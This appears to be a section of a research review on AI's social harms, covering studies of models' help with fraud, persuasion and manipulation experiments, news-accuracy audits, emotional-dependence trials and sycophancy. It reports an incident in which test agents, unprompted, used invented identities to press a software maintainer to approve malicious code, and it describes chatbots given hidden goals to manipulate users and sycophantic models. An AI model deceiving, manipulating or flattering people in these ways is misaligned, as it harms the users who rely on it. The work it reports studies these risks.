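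Larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful, which suggests that safeguards mattered more than ability. Traces of the safeguards could remain even after retraining, as when one uncensored model provided material for a romance scam but advised the scammer to be authentic and honest. Among models that can reason at length before answering, longer reasoning was associated with more help. On average, models helped most with CEO impersonation. This is one of the crimes for which UK losses fell to a record low in 2025, so how much models help is a poor guide to victims' losses.

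### How far to trust the scores

Mai and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's automatic grades with those of human experts, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For actionability, agreement was 0.72 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.85 among the experts. For information access, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76, so GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. Mai and colleagues describe agreement as weaker for information access when they discuss the paper's limits, which doesn't match these results. Some of the rare high grades may still be errors.

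The 88.5% figure has a 94% credible interval of 88.3% to 88.7%. The interval is narrow because there were so many replies, but it doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of crimes or the wording of the requests. For example, the researchers did not include document forgery, a common kind of fraud.

A bigger weakness is that nobody carried out the same tasks with an ordinary search engine. Experts judged what a search would probably have found, so the uplift scores are only estimates. Mai and colleagues say a comparison with unaided web searches would strengthen their conclusions.

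The study also covered only text, although much of the reported fraud involving AI uses fake images or video. The researchers tried only low-effort ways to get past the safeguards, and a skilled and persistent criminal would probably get more help from the models. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The results are therefore a baseline for repeating the test, but weak evidence of how much help a criminal could get at the end of 2026.

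### Tests on people

A grader can judge whether a scam message looks usable, but testing whether it works requires human recipients. Mai and colleagues describe a study by Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen, who tested whether six language models would write phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into revealing information or opening a harmful link. In the study, AI-written emails deceived 11% of older volunteers.

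That result estimates harm per exposure, counting a successful deception as the harm. It doesn't measure uplift, which would require sending emails written by human scammers to similar volunteers. If those also deceived 11%, AI would have made the emails cheaper but no more convincing. The rate could also differ outside a study, where spam filters stop some emails and recipients have not agreed to take part in research. Someone who falls for an email may still realise the mistake before losing any money.

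Conversations may be more dangerous than single emails because the scammer can respond to doubts. Persuasion experiments test that ability more directly, but the aim is usually to change opinions, which is different from getting someone to hand over their savings.

AI agents have also tried to deceive people without being told to. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents had targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. In one case, they used invented identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so 10 in 122 is not a rate for products in public use.

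### Why fraud could grow when tests find little uplift

The most important explanation may be cost. Suppose a gang has a budget $B$, each attempt costs $c$, and a share $p$ of attempts succeed. The number of victims $V$ is then

$$V = \frac{B}{c} \times p$$

In an invented example, a gang spends £10,000 on attempts that cost £1 each, and 1 in 1,000 succeeds, producing 10 victims. If AI cuts the cost to 10p, the same budget pays for 100,000 attempts and produces 100 victims. Even if the AI's messages succeed only half as often, there are 50 victims, five times as many as before. A researcher who compared only the messages would find the AI's less convincing and miss this increase. In the harm sum, the increase comes from greater exposure, since harm per exposure falls.

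This fits what OpenAI and other sources describe, since translation and routine messages help scammers mainly by saving labour. Saving labour would also make smaller thefts worthwhile. Open Banking found more frequent but lower-value cases in the first quarter of 2026, with an average loss of £676. Purchase scams, which made up about 69% of authorised push payment cases in the first half of the year, cost victims roughly £690 each, according to Business Quarter. But small thefts could also be increasing because people shop online more, or because victims who expect a refund are more willing to report them.

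To test the cost explanation, researchers could measure how many hours people need to prepare a simulated scam with and without AI, and how good the result is. Police could look for the same effect in records seized from scam operations by comparing how many people each worker contacted before and after the operation adopted AI.

Another possible explanation is that AISI's test left out voice and images. AISI is particularly concerned about synthetic audio and video that criminals could use while interacting with a victim. The FBI recorded more than $5 million in AI-related losses from "distress" scams, in which the caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. That is less than 1% of the AI-related losses it recorded, though many victims may not have known that the voice was fake.

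UK scams that began by phone or text accounted for 28% of authorised push payment losses in 2025 and 33% in the first half of 2026. Cloned voices could have contributed to this increase, but so could ordinary callers choosing richer targets. If voice cloning is the main cause, losses should grow fastest in scams that involve a call, and recordings of those calls should contain more synthetic speech each year. Trials in which volunteers receive calls from either a person or a cloned voice would show whether cloned voices deceive more people.

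Models without safeguards could also explain the difference. The uncensored models produced ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of replies, four times the overall rate. AISI notes that companies are compressing models until they can run on a smartphone, and that some release them openly. If criminals mostly use such models, developers' threat reports will miss this use, and banning ChatGPT accounts will do little to reduce fraud. Investigators could check this by recording which models they find on seized devices. Repeating AISI's test on newer models, protected and uncensored, would show how much has changed since 2025. Mai and colleagues offer the prompts and grading instructions to verified researchers.

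As with the incident databases, the rise may be in reporting rather than in crime. The FBI's figures for 2026 will allow the first comparison with 2025, but by then victims may be more likely to suspect or blame AI. It would be more reliable for investigators to examine a random sample of complaints each year, applying the same rules to the messages, recordings and payment records. Automatic detectors can't reliably identify AI-written text, so many cases would remain uncertain. The investigators would therefore need to publish the share they couldn't classify. If that share fell by as much as confirmed AI cases rose, the rise might only mean that investigators had classified more of the cases.

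## Experiments on persuasion and trust in information

Scammers, political campaigns and chatbot companies could use AI to change what people think or do. Experiments can measure how well this works, but they measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse, and a chatbot could cause any one of them without the others. The first is a false belief, such as a mistaken belief about crime rates. The second is a changed opinion, such as moving from opposing a policy to supporting it, perhaps for good reasons. The third is general distrust, where someone stops trusting accurate news along with inaccurate news.

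### How researchers measure a change of opinion

In the usual experiment, people rate how much they agree with a statement, often from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to one that discusses something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

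An effect of 10 points on this scale is an average, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five may have moved by 50 and the rest not at all. Other studies report the change in the percentage of people who support a policy, and those percentage points are not interchangeable with points on this scale.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a *Science* paper led by AISI and Oxford researchers. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

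The researchers also found that post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model answers, affected persuasiveness more than model size did. In one method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

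| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher, among models with the same post-training |

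Adapting the argument to the user's views and background added only 0.4 points.

The most persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims, and many of those claims were wrong. An automatic fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims in the study as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when researchers told it to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% when they gave it other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

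The errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When researchers told one large model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Another training method raised accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points without reducing persuasion, so a persuasive chatbot doesn't have to be this unreliable. The study shows that participants encountered many false claims, but not how many they came to believe, because it measured only their opinions about policies.

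### Debaters, canvassers and real money

A 9-point effect is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did. It beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

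The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After about eight hours of this coaching, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. The coached debaters tied with the AI only when the researchers limited it to similar lengths and speeds.

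This suggests that AI led because it could deliver more information, which makes text a favourable medium for it. Canvassers probably do most of their work aloud, where neither a person nor an AI can deliver 300 words in a second. Repeating the contest by voice would show how much of the lead remains.

In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to one of 18 canvassers raised it by 7p. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but that ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 15p difference between the two effects is more certain.

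In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

AISI researchers have also tested whether chatbots can persuade people to act politically. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), 14,779 UK adults talked to a model about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or about something neutral. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. A persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

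The strategies that changed opinions most were not the best at getting people to sign. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to raise support for a petition, but it ranked last of eight strategies at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore use a chatbot to gain many signatures without changing anyone's opinion.

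The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on petition signing. But they compared only 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study and eight strategies in the second. With 15 combinations, they could easily have missed a true correlation of about 0.5. Signing a petition also takes little effort, so the result may not apply to voting or to changing a medical decision.

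### Whether persuasion in a study becomes influence

In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that such studies remove obstacles to persuasion that exist in the real world. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful but not revolutionary saving.

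Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the argument in conditions closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

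The covert version moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on this measure may have been zero. A more sensitive index of three questions, scored from 1 to 5, shifted by 0.49 points after the open conversation and by 0.05 after covert persuasion, a change only just distinguishable from chance.

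This is partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue about basic income, which it mentioned in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% never saw one.

Most of the gap comes from the covert message being weaker, and a smaller part comes from fewer people hearing it. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the 0.05-point shift by that share gives an effect of roughly 0.09 points for those who heard it, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Exposure therefore explains a factor of about two, and the weaker message explains a factor of about five. When basic income came up, the covert version typically used 54 words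 on it, compared with 212 in the open version.

Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the time their effect was measured. Among people who had an opening for the argument in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing it was about two fifths of the open conversation's. That comparison is less reliable because participants' own behaviour determined who was in the group.

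Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not send detectably fewer messages during the study. A company that argued more forcefully might persuade more people but would be easier to catch.

The best reply to Simon is that influence can be large in total even if it is weak for each person. In a hypothetical election, 10 million voters use the same chatbot, and the company that runs it secretly raises their support for one side by 1 percentage point. The company would only need to change an instruction to do this, and that side would gain 100,000 supporters. To gain as many through open conversations that raise support by 21 points, the side would have to hold them with about 476,000 people, nearly 5% of the users, which few campaigns could arrange.

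People also already ask chatbots about politics without anyone arranging the conversation, and models may not refuse to take a side. In Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the chatbots carried out their assigned persuasion task every time. Velez and colleagues tested only a restrained instruction, not a model trained to persuade.

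The reply shows why a 1-point effect could matter in a close election, but it doesn't show that chatbots could quietly transform public opinion. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and still found very little effect. They expect the effect to be smaller on a more familiar and divisive issue. They also cite a sample of US conversations with Claude from September 2026, in which only about 0.5% concerned elections or voting.

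### Manipulation in financial, emotional and health choices

Persuasion can leave people better informed, whereas manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for example through invented urgency or guilt. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested manipulation on 233 people who faced imaginary decisions about either purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that would make the buyer dependent on it, or blaming oneself for a quarrel. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI and rated them again.

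An experiment compared three AIs that talked with people about financial and emotional decisions. The first tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, about 62% of choices shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the second AI, compared with 28% or 36% with the first (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional decisions, the shares were 42% with the second AI and 13% with the first. The list of tactics made no clear difference, and most people described the manipulative AIs as helpful.

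These effects are large, but the study had only about 39 people for each combination of AI and type of decision. Participants did not risk real money or friendships. Everyone talked to an AI, so the results don't show how people would have chosen without one.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at Google DeepMind, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro. They asked 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to make decisions about public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, and others to one given a hidden goal but no such instruction. A third group read cards also slanted towards one side, so the experiment measured how much conversation added to the effect of one-sided reading. Participants believed they could spend part of a real bonus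 on their choice.

In the policy and investment tasks, both versions of the model generally changed more minds than the cards did. In the health task, the model instructed to manipulate led more people to switch supplements, but the one without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening the preferences people already had. Because the results varied by task, it is risky to apply Sabour and colleagues' figures to other kinds of decision.

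The experiment also showed a weakness in tests that examine only a model's output. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was instructed to use them, and 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions were about equally successful at changing what people believed and did. A test that counted manipulative phrases would therefore have rated the instructed version as more than three times as dangerous.

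### Whether chatbots leave voters misinformed

Most people who ask chatbots about politics use ordinary ones rather than persuasive ones with a hidden goal, and the main danger for them is being told something false. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues' *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that 87% of the UK voters who told AISI they had researched the 2024 election with a chatbot found it accurate, though this figure measures the voters' trust and not how accurate the chatbots were.

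The same researchers therefore ran a trial with 1,147 UK residents. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again. In both groups, research raised belief in the true statements and lowered belief in the false ones. The chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, similarly found little difference between ChatGPT and Google in two US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety.

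Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search were equally good, which is a little stronger than their data support. On their scale, doing research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26. The chatbot's advantage over search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The trial therefore rules out chatbots being much worse than search, but they could still be worse by up to about a third of the benefit of doing research, or better by up to half of it.

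In a follow-up, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to agree with the user did not detectably change its effect on beliefs. The apparent conflict with the persuasion experiments may arise because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. These participants were also trying to find something out, which may have made them harder to persuade.

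The results of an audit by broadcasters are much less encouraging. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025 and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, according to the EBU's press release (2025). Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers, and 20% had major errors of fact.

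Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that the share of answers to the BBC's questions with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37%. These figures describe products from mid-2025, which newer models have since replaced.

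The findings of the audit and the trial can both be right. An answer with a missing source can still leave the reader with a true belief, so the 20% with errors of fact is the more relevant figure. The trial also covered long-running issues, whereas the broadcasters asked about current events, on which a model is more likely to be out of date. The audit did not measure what anyone believed after reading the answers, or grade search results by the same standard. The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers, which gives them a reason to be strict. Their figures are best used as a measure of exposure to poor answers. The EBU cites a survey in which 7% of people who follow the news online, and 15% of those under 25, got news from an AI assistant.

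### Whether synthetic content lowers trust in true content

People could hold accurate beliefs about every story they check and still trust the news less, because they know any picture or article might be fake. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a further danger called the liar's dividend, in which someone caught in a genuine recording escapes blame by claiming AI made it.

Experiments give some support to a narrower version of this worry. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people thought a text less accurate when a label attributed it to AI, and they were less interested in the policy it described. But the label had no detectable effect on their support for the policy or their concern about misinformation online. The label mostly reduced trust in the labelled text itself, which is harmful if the text is true.

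*Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) found that people generally trusted AI-written news articles as much as human-written ones. If readers can't tell unlabelled AI writing from human writing, AI can make false stories as believable as a person could, and readers who become suspicious have no reliable way to avoid distrusting genuine work too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of such suspicions in online book reviews, describes earlier research in which trust fell when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. In such a market, authors who haven't used AI can also lose readers' trust.

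None of this establishes a general loss of trust. AISI's trial measured trust in institutions, experts and the media, and found no detectable difference between people who used chatbots and people who used search. But participants spent an average of less than 20 minutes on their research, and distrust probably builds up over months, through news about fakes as well as the fakes themselves. A better test would show a randomly chosen group a series of fakes, tell them afterwards that the items were fake, and then check for several months whether they trusted unrelated true stories less than a control group did.

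### Who is more easily moved

The strongest evidence concerns people's starting opinions. In the *Science* study, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement, compared with 9.4 among all participants. The sample was large enough to make this reliable, but opponents aren't necessarily more gullible, because someone who starts at 20 out of 100 has more room to move up than someone who starts at 80.

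Trust in AI is a plausible second factor. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was nearly three times as large among people who trusted the chatbot, but that gap could easily have arisen by chance.

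Evidence about personal characteristics is weaker. Sabour and colleagues linked low self-esteem to worse financial choices, and a link that strong would appear by chance about 3 times in 100. They examined many traits in a small sample, so one or two such results would be unsurprising even if none of the traits mattered. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. This result compares AI with human persuaders and doesn't show who is easiest to persuade.

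The effects may also differ by country. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. However, they compared how often people changed their answers or accepted an offer, without subtracting the effect of the cards alone in each country. Participants in India may have responded differently to the tasks whether or not they talked to an AI.

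The people most at risk are largely missing from this research. Sabour and colleagues screened out anyone whose physical or mental health might make the experiment distressing, which was ethically right. Most of the other experiments recruited adults who sign up for paid online studies and can hold a written conversation about politics, so they are unlikely to have included people with dementia who talk to a chatbot every evening.

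## Trials of emotional dependence and wellbeing

Most persuasion experiments last only minutes, but researchers who study emotional dependence follow the same people for weeks or months. They ask about loneliness, attachment to the AI, distress at losing it, time spent with other people, and symptoms of depression and anxiety. These outcomes can move in different directions. For example, a person may feel less lonely after an evening with a chatbot but still see less of their friends.

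Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may keep wanting to bet while enjoying it less and less. User ratings mostly measure liking, so a company that relied on them could miss growing dependence.

### How AISI and Oxford tuned a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long trial with roughly 2,000 participants, and its entry questionnaire produced AISI's figures on emotional use of AI. They randomly assigned participants to versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how much they behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and life experience, and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and impersonal. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half debated UK policy, in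 weekday conversations of 5 to 10 minutes each.

The researchers could have described each personality in a written instruction, but users can often talk a model out of its instructions. They used a steering vector instead, which is a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity. Language models wrote about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. A training program then found a vector that made the first kind of reply more likely when added and the second kind more likely when subtracted. In symbols,

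$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $h$ is the activity at one layer of the model, $v$ is the vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. The researchers used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. When simulated users asked for a different style, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

### Liking faded while wanting grew

The table shows how much higher the two relationship-seeking versions scored than the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

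| What participants reported | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (could easily be chance) |
| They felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
| They were sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| They relied on the AI | +2.7 |
| The AI was more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| They were likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

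In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Participants also felt less understood over time. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, so it may partly be a reaction to the approaching loss of access.

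The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end of the trial, they announced that the servers would shut down and offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% accepted. Their odds of accepting were twice those of 1,506 people in a parallel trial who had only one session with the AI. However, people who used the warm and cold versions said goodbye at similar rates on average, and some people may just have been polite.

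Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compared these doses with the behaviour of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models became more relationship-seeking each year. The median 2025 model behaved like a dose of 0.28, so commercial models were moving towards the level that produced the most attachment.

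The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their liking fell over the month while their sadness at stopping rose. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When the researchers compared emotional conversations with a warm version to political conversations with a cold one, it was one more person for every 11. But the classification used only the direction of each trend, so even very small changes in liking and sadness were enough. The pattern may be an early sign of dependence, but it is far from sufficient for a diagnosis.

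### What a month of conversation did for wellbeing

Kirk and colleagues found that warmth made no detectable difference to wellbeing by the end of the month. The effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's scores vary (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The effect on social health, which covers loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). Participants' mood improved slightly more after a conversation with a warm version, but that benefit shrank over the month.

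People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The gap of 0.06 SD would move an average person down about two places in a ranking of 100. It doesn't prove that emotional conversations harmed anyone, because both groups talked to an AI. Compared with people in the single-session trial, those who discussed politics for a month ended up better off, and those who discussed emotional topics for a month were about the same. Emotional conversations may therefore have been a missed opportunity more than a direct harm, but the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

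*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a similar four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 participants sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether their conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. None of the randomised conditions had a significant effect.

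The trial's better-known result, that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, is a correlation. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, lonely people may have used it more, or something else, such as a divorce or a lost job, could have caused both. The random assignment can't separate these explanations because the researchers did not assign the amount of use.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted later increases in emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. People who felt less socially connected, on a broader measure, also went on to use chatbots more. The order of these changes is some evidence of cause and effect, but a third factor could still explain both.

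### Whether following a chatbot's advice helps

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports another AISI trial, in which 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even among people who rated their problem as very serious, 62% said they had followed the advice.

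The advice did not leave people who discussed a problem better off. Their wellbeing was slightly lower than the control group's immediately after the conversation, and the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true among people given advice about their hobbies. People who were already motivated to change something may have been more likely both to act and to feel better.

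The chatbot in this trial was also safer than the public version because a second model checked every reply and replaced those that looked harmful. The researchers judged only 0.09% of replies potentially harmful, but without the filter, 22 participants (about 1%) would have seen at least one.

### Comparisons with people who did not use a chatbot

Neither AISI trial had a randomised group that used no AI, so neither can show whether chatbots are better or worse for people than using no AI. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) included such a group. They asked half of a large group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Fortune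 reports that the trial had 12,365 participants, and that the AI group found the conversations pleasant but spent less time with friends and family (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*).

This is the strongest evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can harm wellbeing on average. However, participants in the AI group were required to talk about themselves every day. Fréget suggested to Fortune that some conversations may prolong brooding or reinforce grievances. Daily reflection might do that even without an AI. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a private diary would help to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reflection.

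A smaller trial did include a writing group. Researchers led from the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend, or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student reported lower loneliness afterwards, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) gives the reductions as about 9% for texting a student and 2% each for the chatbot and the journal. With roughly 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm from the chatbot.

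Other experiments have found clearer benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In their week-long experiment with about 1,100 people, daily users reported an average fall of 16 points on a 100-point loneliness scale, according to To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?*. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that brief conversations about emotional topics lifted people's mood more than journaling.

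The difference in timing could explain part of the conflict. A conversation with an AI may bring relief that evening but replace time with friends, and losing that time may matter more after a month. But the tools also differed. The French trial used ordinary AI tools, while De Freitas and colleagues built a companion for the purpose. A trial that kept the same companion for six months and measured loneliness daily and at the end would show whether the benefit lasts.

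### Sycophancy and judgement

Sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users or flattering them, matters more if people follow chatbots' advice as readily as they did in AISI's trial. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were in the right and less inclined to consider others, for example by making amends after a quarrel. Yet people rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. When the work appeared in *Science* in March 2026, HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reported that chatbots tended to go along even with users who described harmful or illegal behaviour.

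These experiments measured what people intended to do, so they can't show how many friendships or marriages suffered. The results do suggest that training models on user ratings could make sycophancy worse.

Sycophancy is most common on emotional topics. Anthropic's 2026 study, as quoted by Willison, used an automatic classifier and found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy also increases with warmth. When Kirk and colleagues raised their model's warmth dose from −1.5 to 1.5, its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%.

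*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, compared how models respond to questions and to statements that express different degrees of certainty. Models were much more sycophantic in response to statements, especially when the user sounded more certain or wrote in the first person. "I'm sure my sister is being selfish" is therefore more likely to get agreement than "Is my sister being selfish?" Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

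Developers could make that change without asking users to write differently, but someone who sounds certain may also be upset, and a neutral question leaves that out. *FIGS* (September 2026) tested whether models could disagree with users and still acknowledge their feelings. One prompt told models to hold their position under pressure while staying warm.

| Model | Sycophancy without the prompt | With the prompt |
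|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

With this prompt, the models almost always acknowledged users' feelings. A colder, purely factual prompt reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points, but the models then failed to acknowledge feelings in 8% to 42% of cases. These tests suggest that a developer can remove much of the sycophancy without making the chatbot cold.

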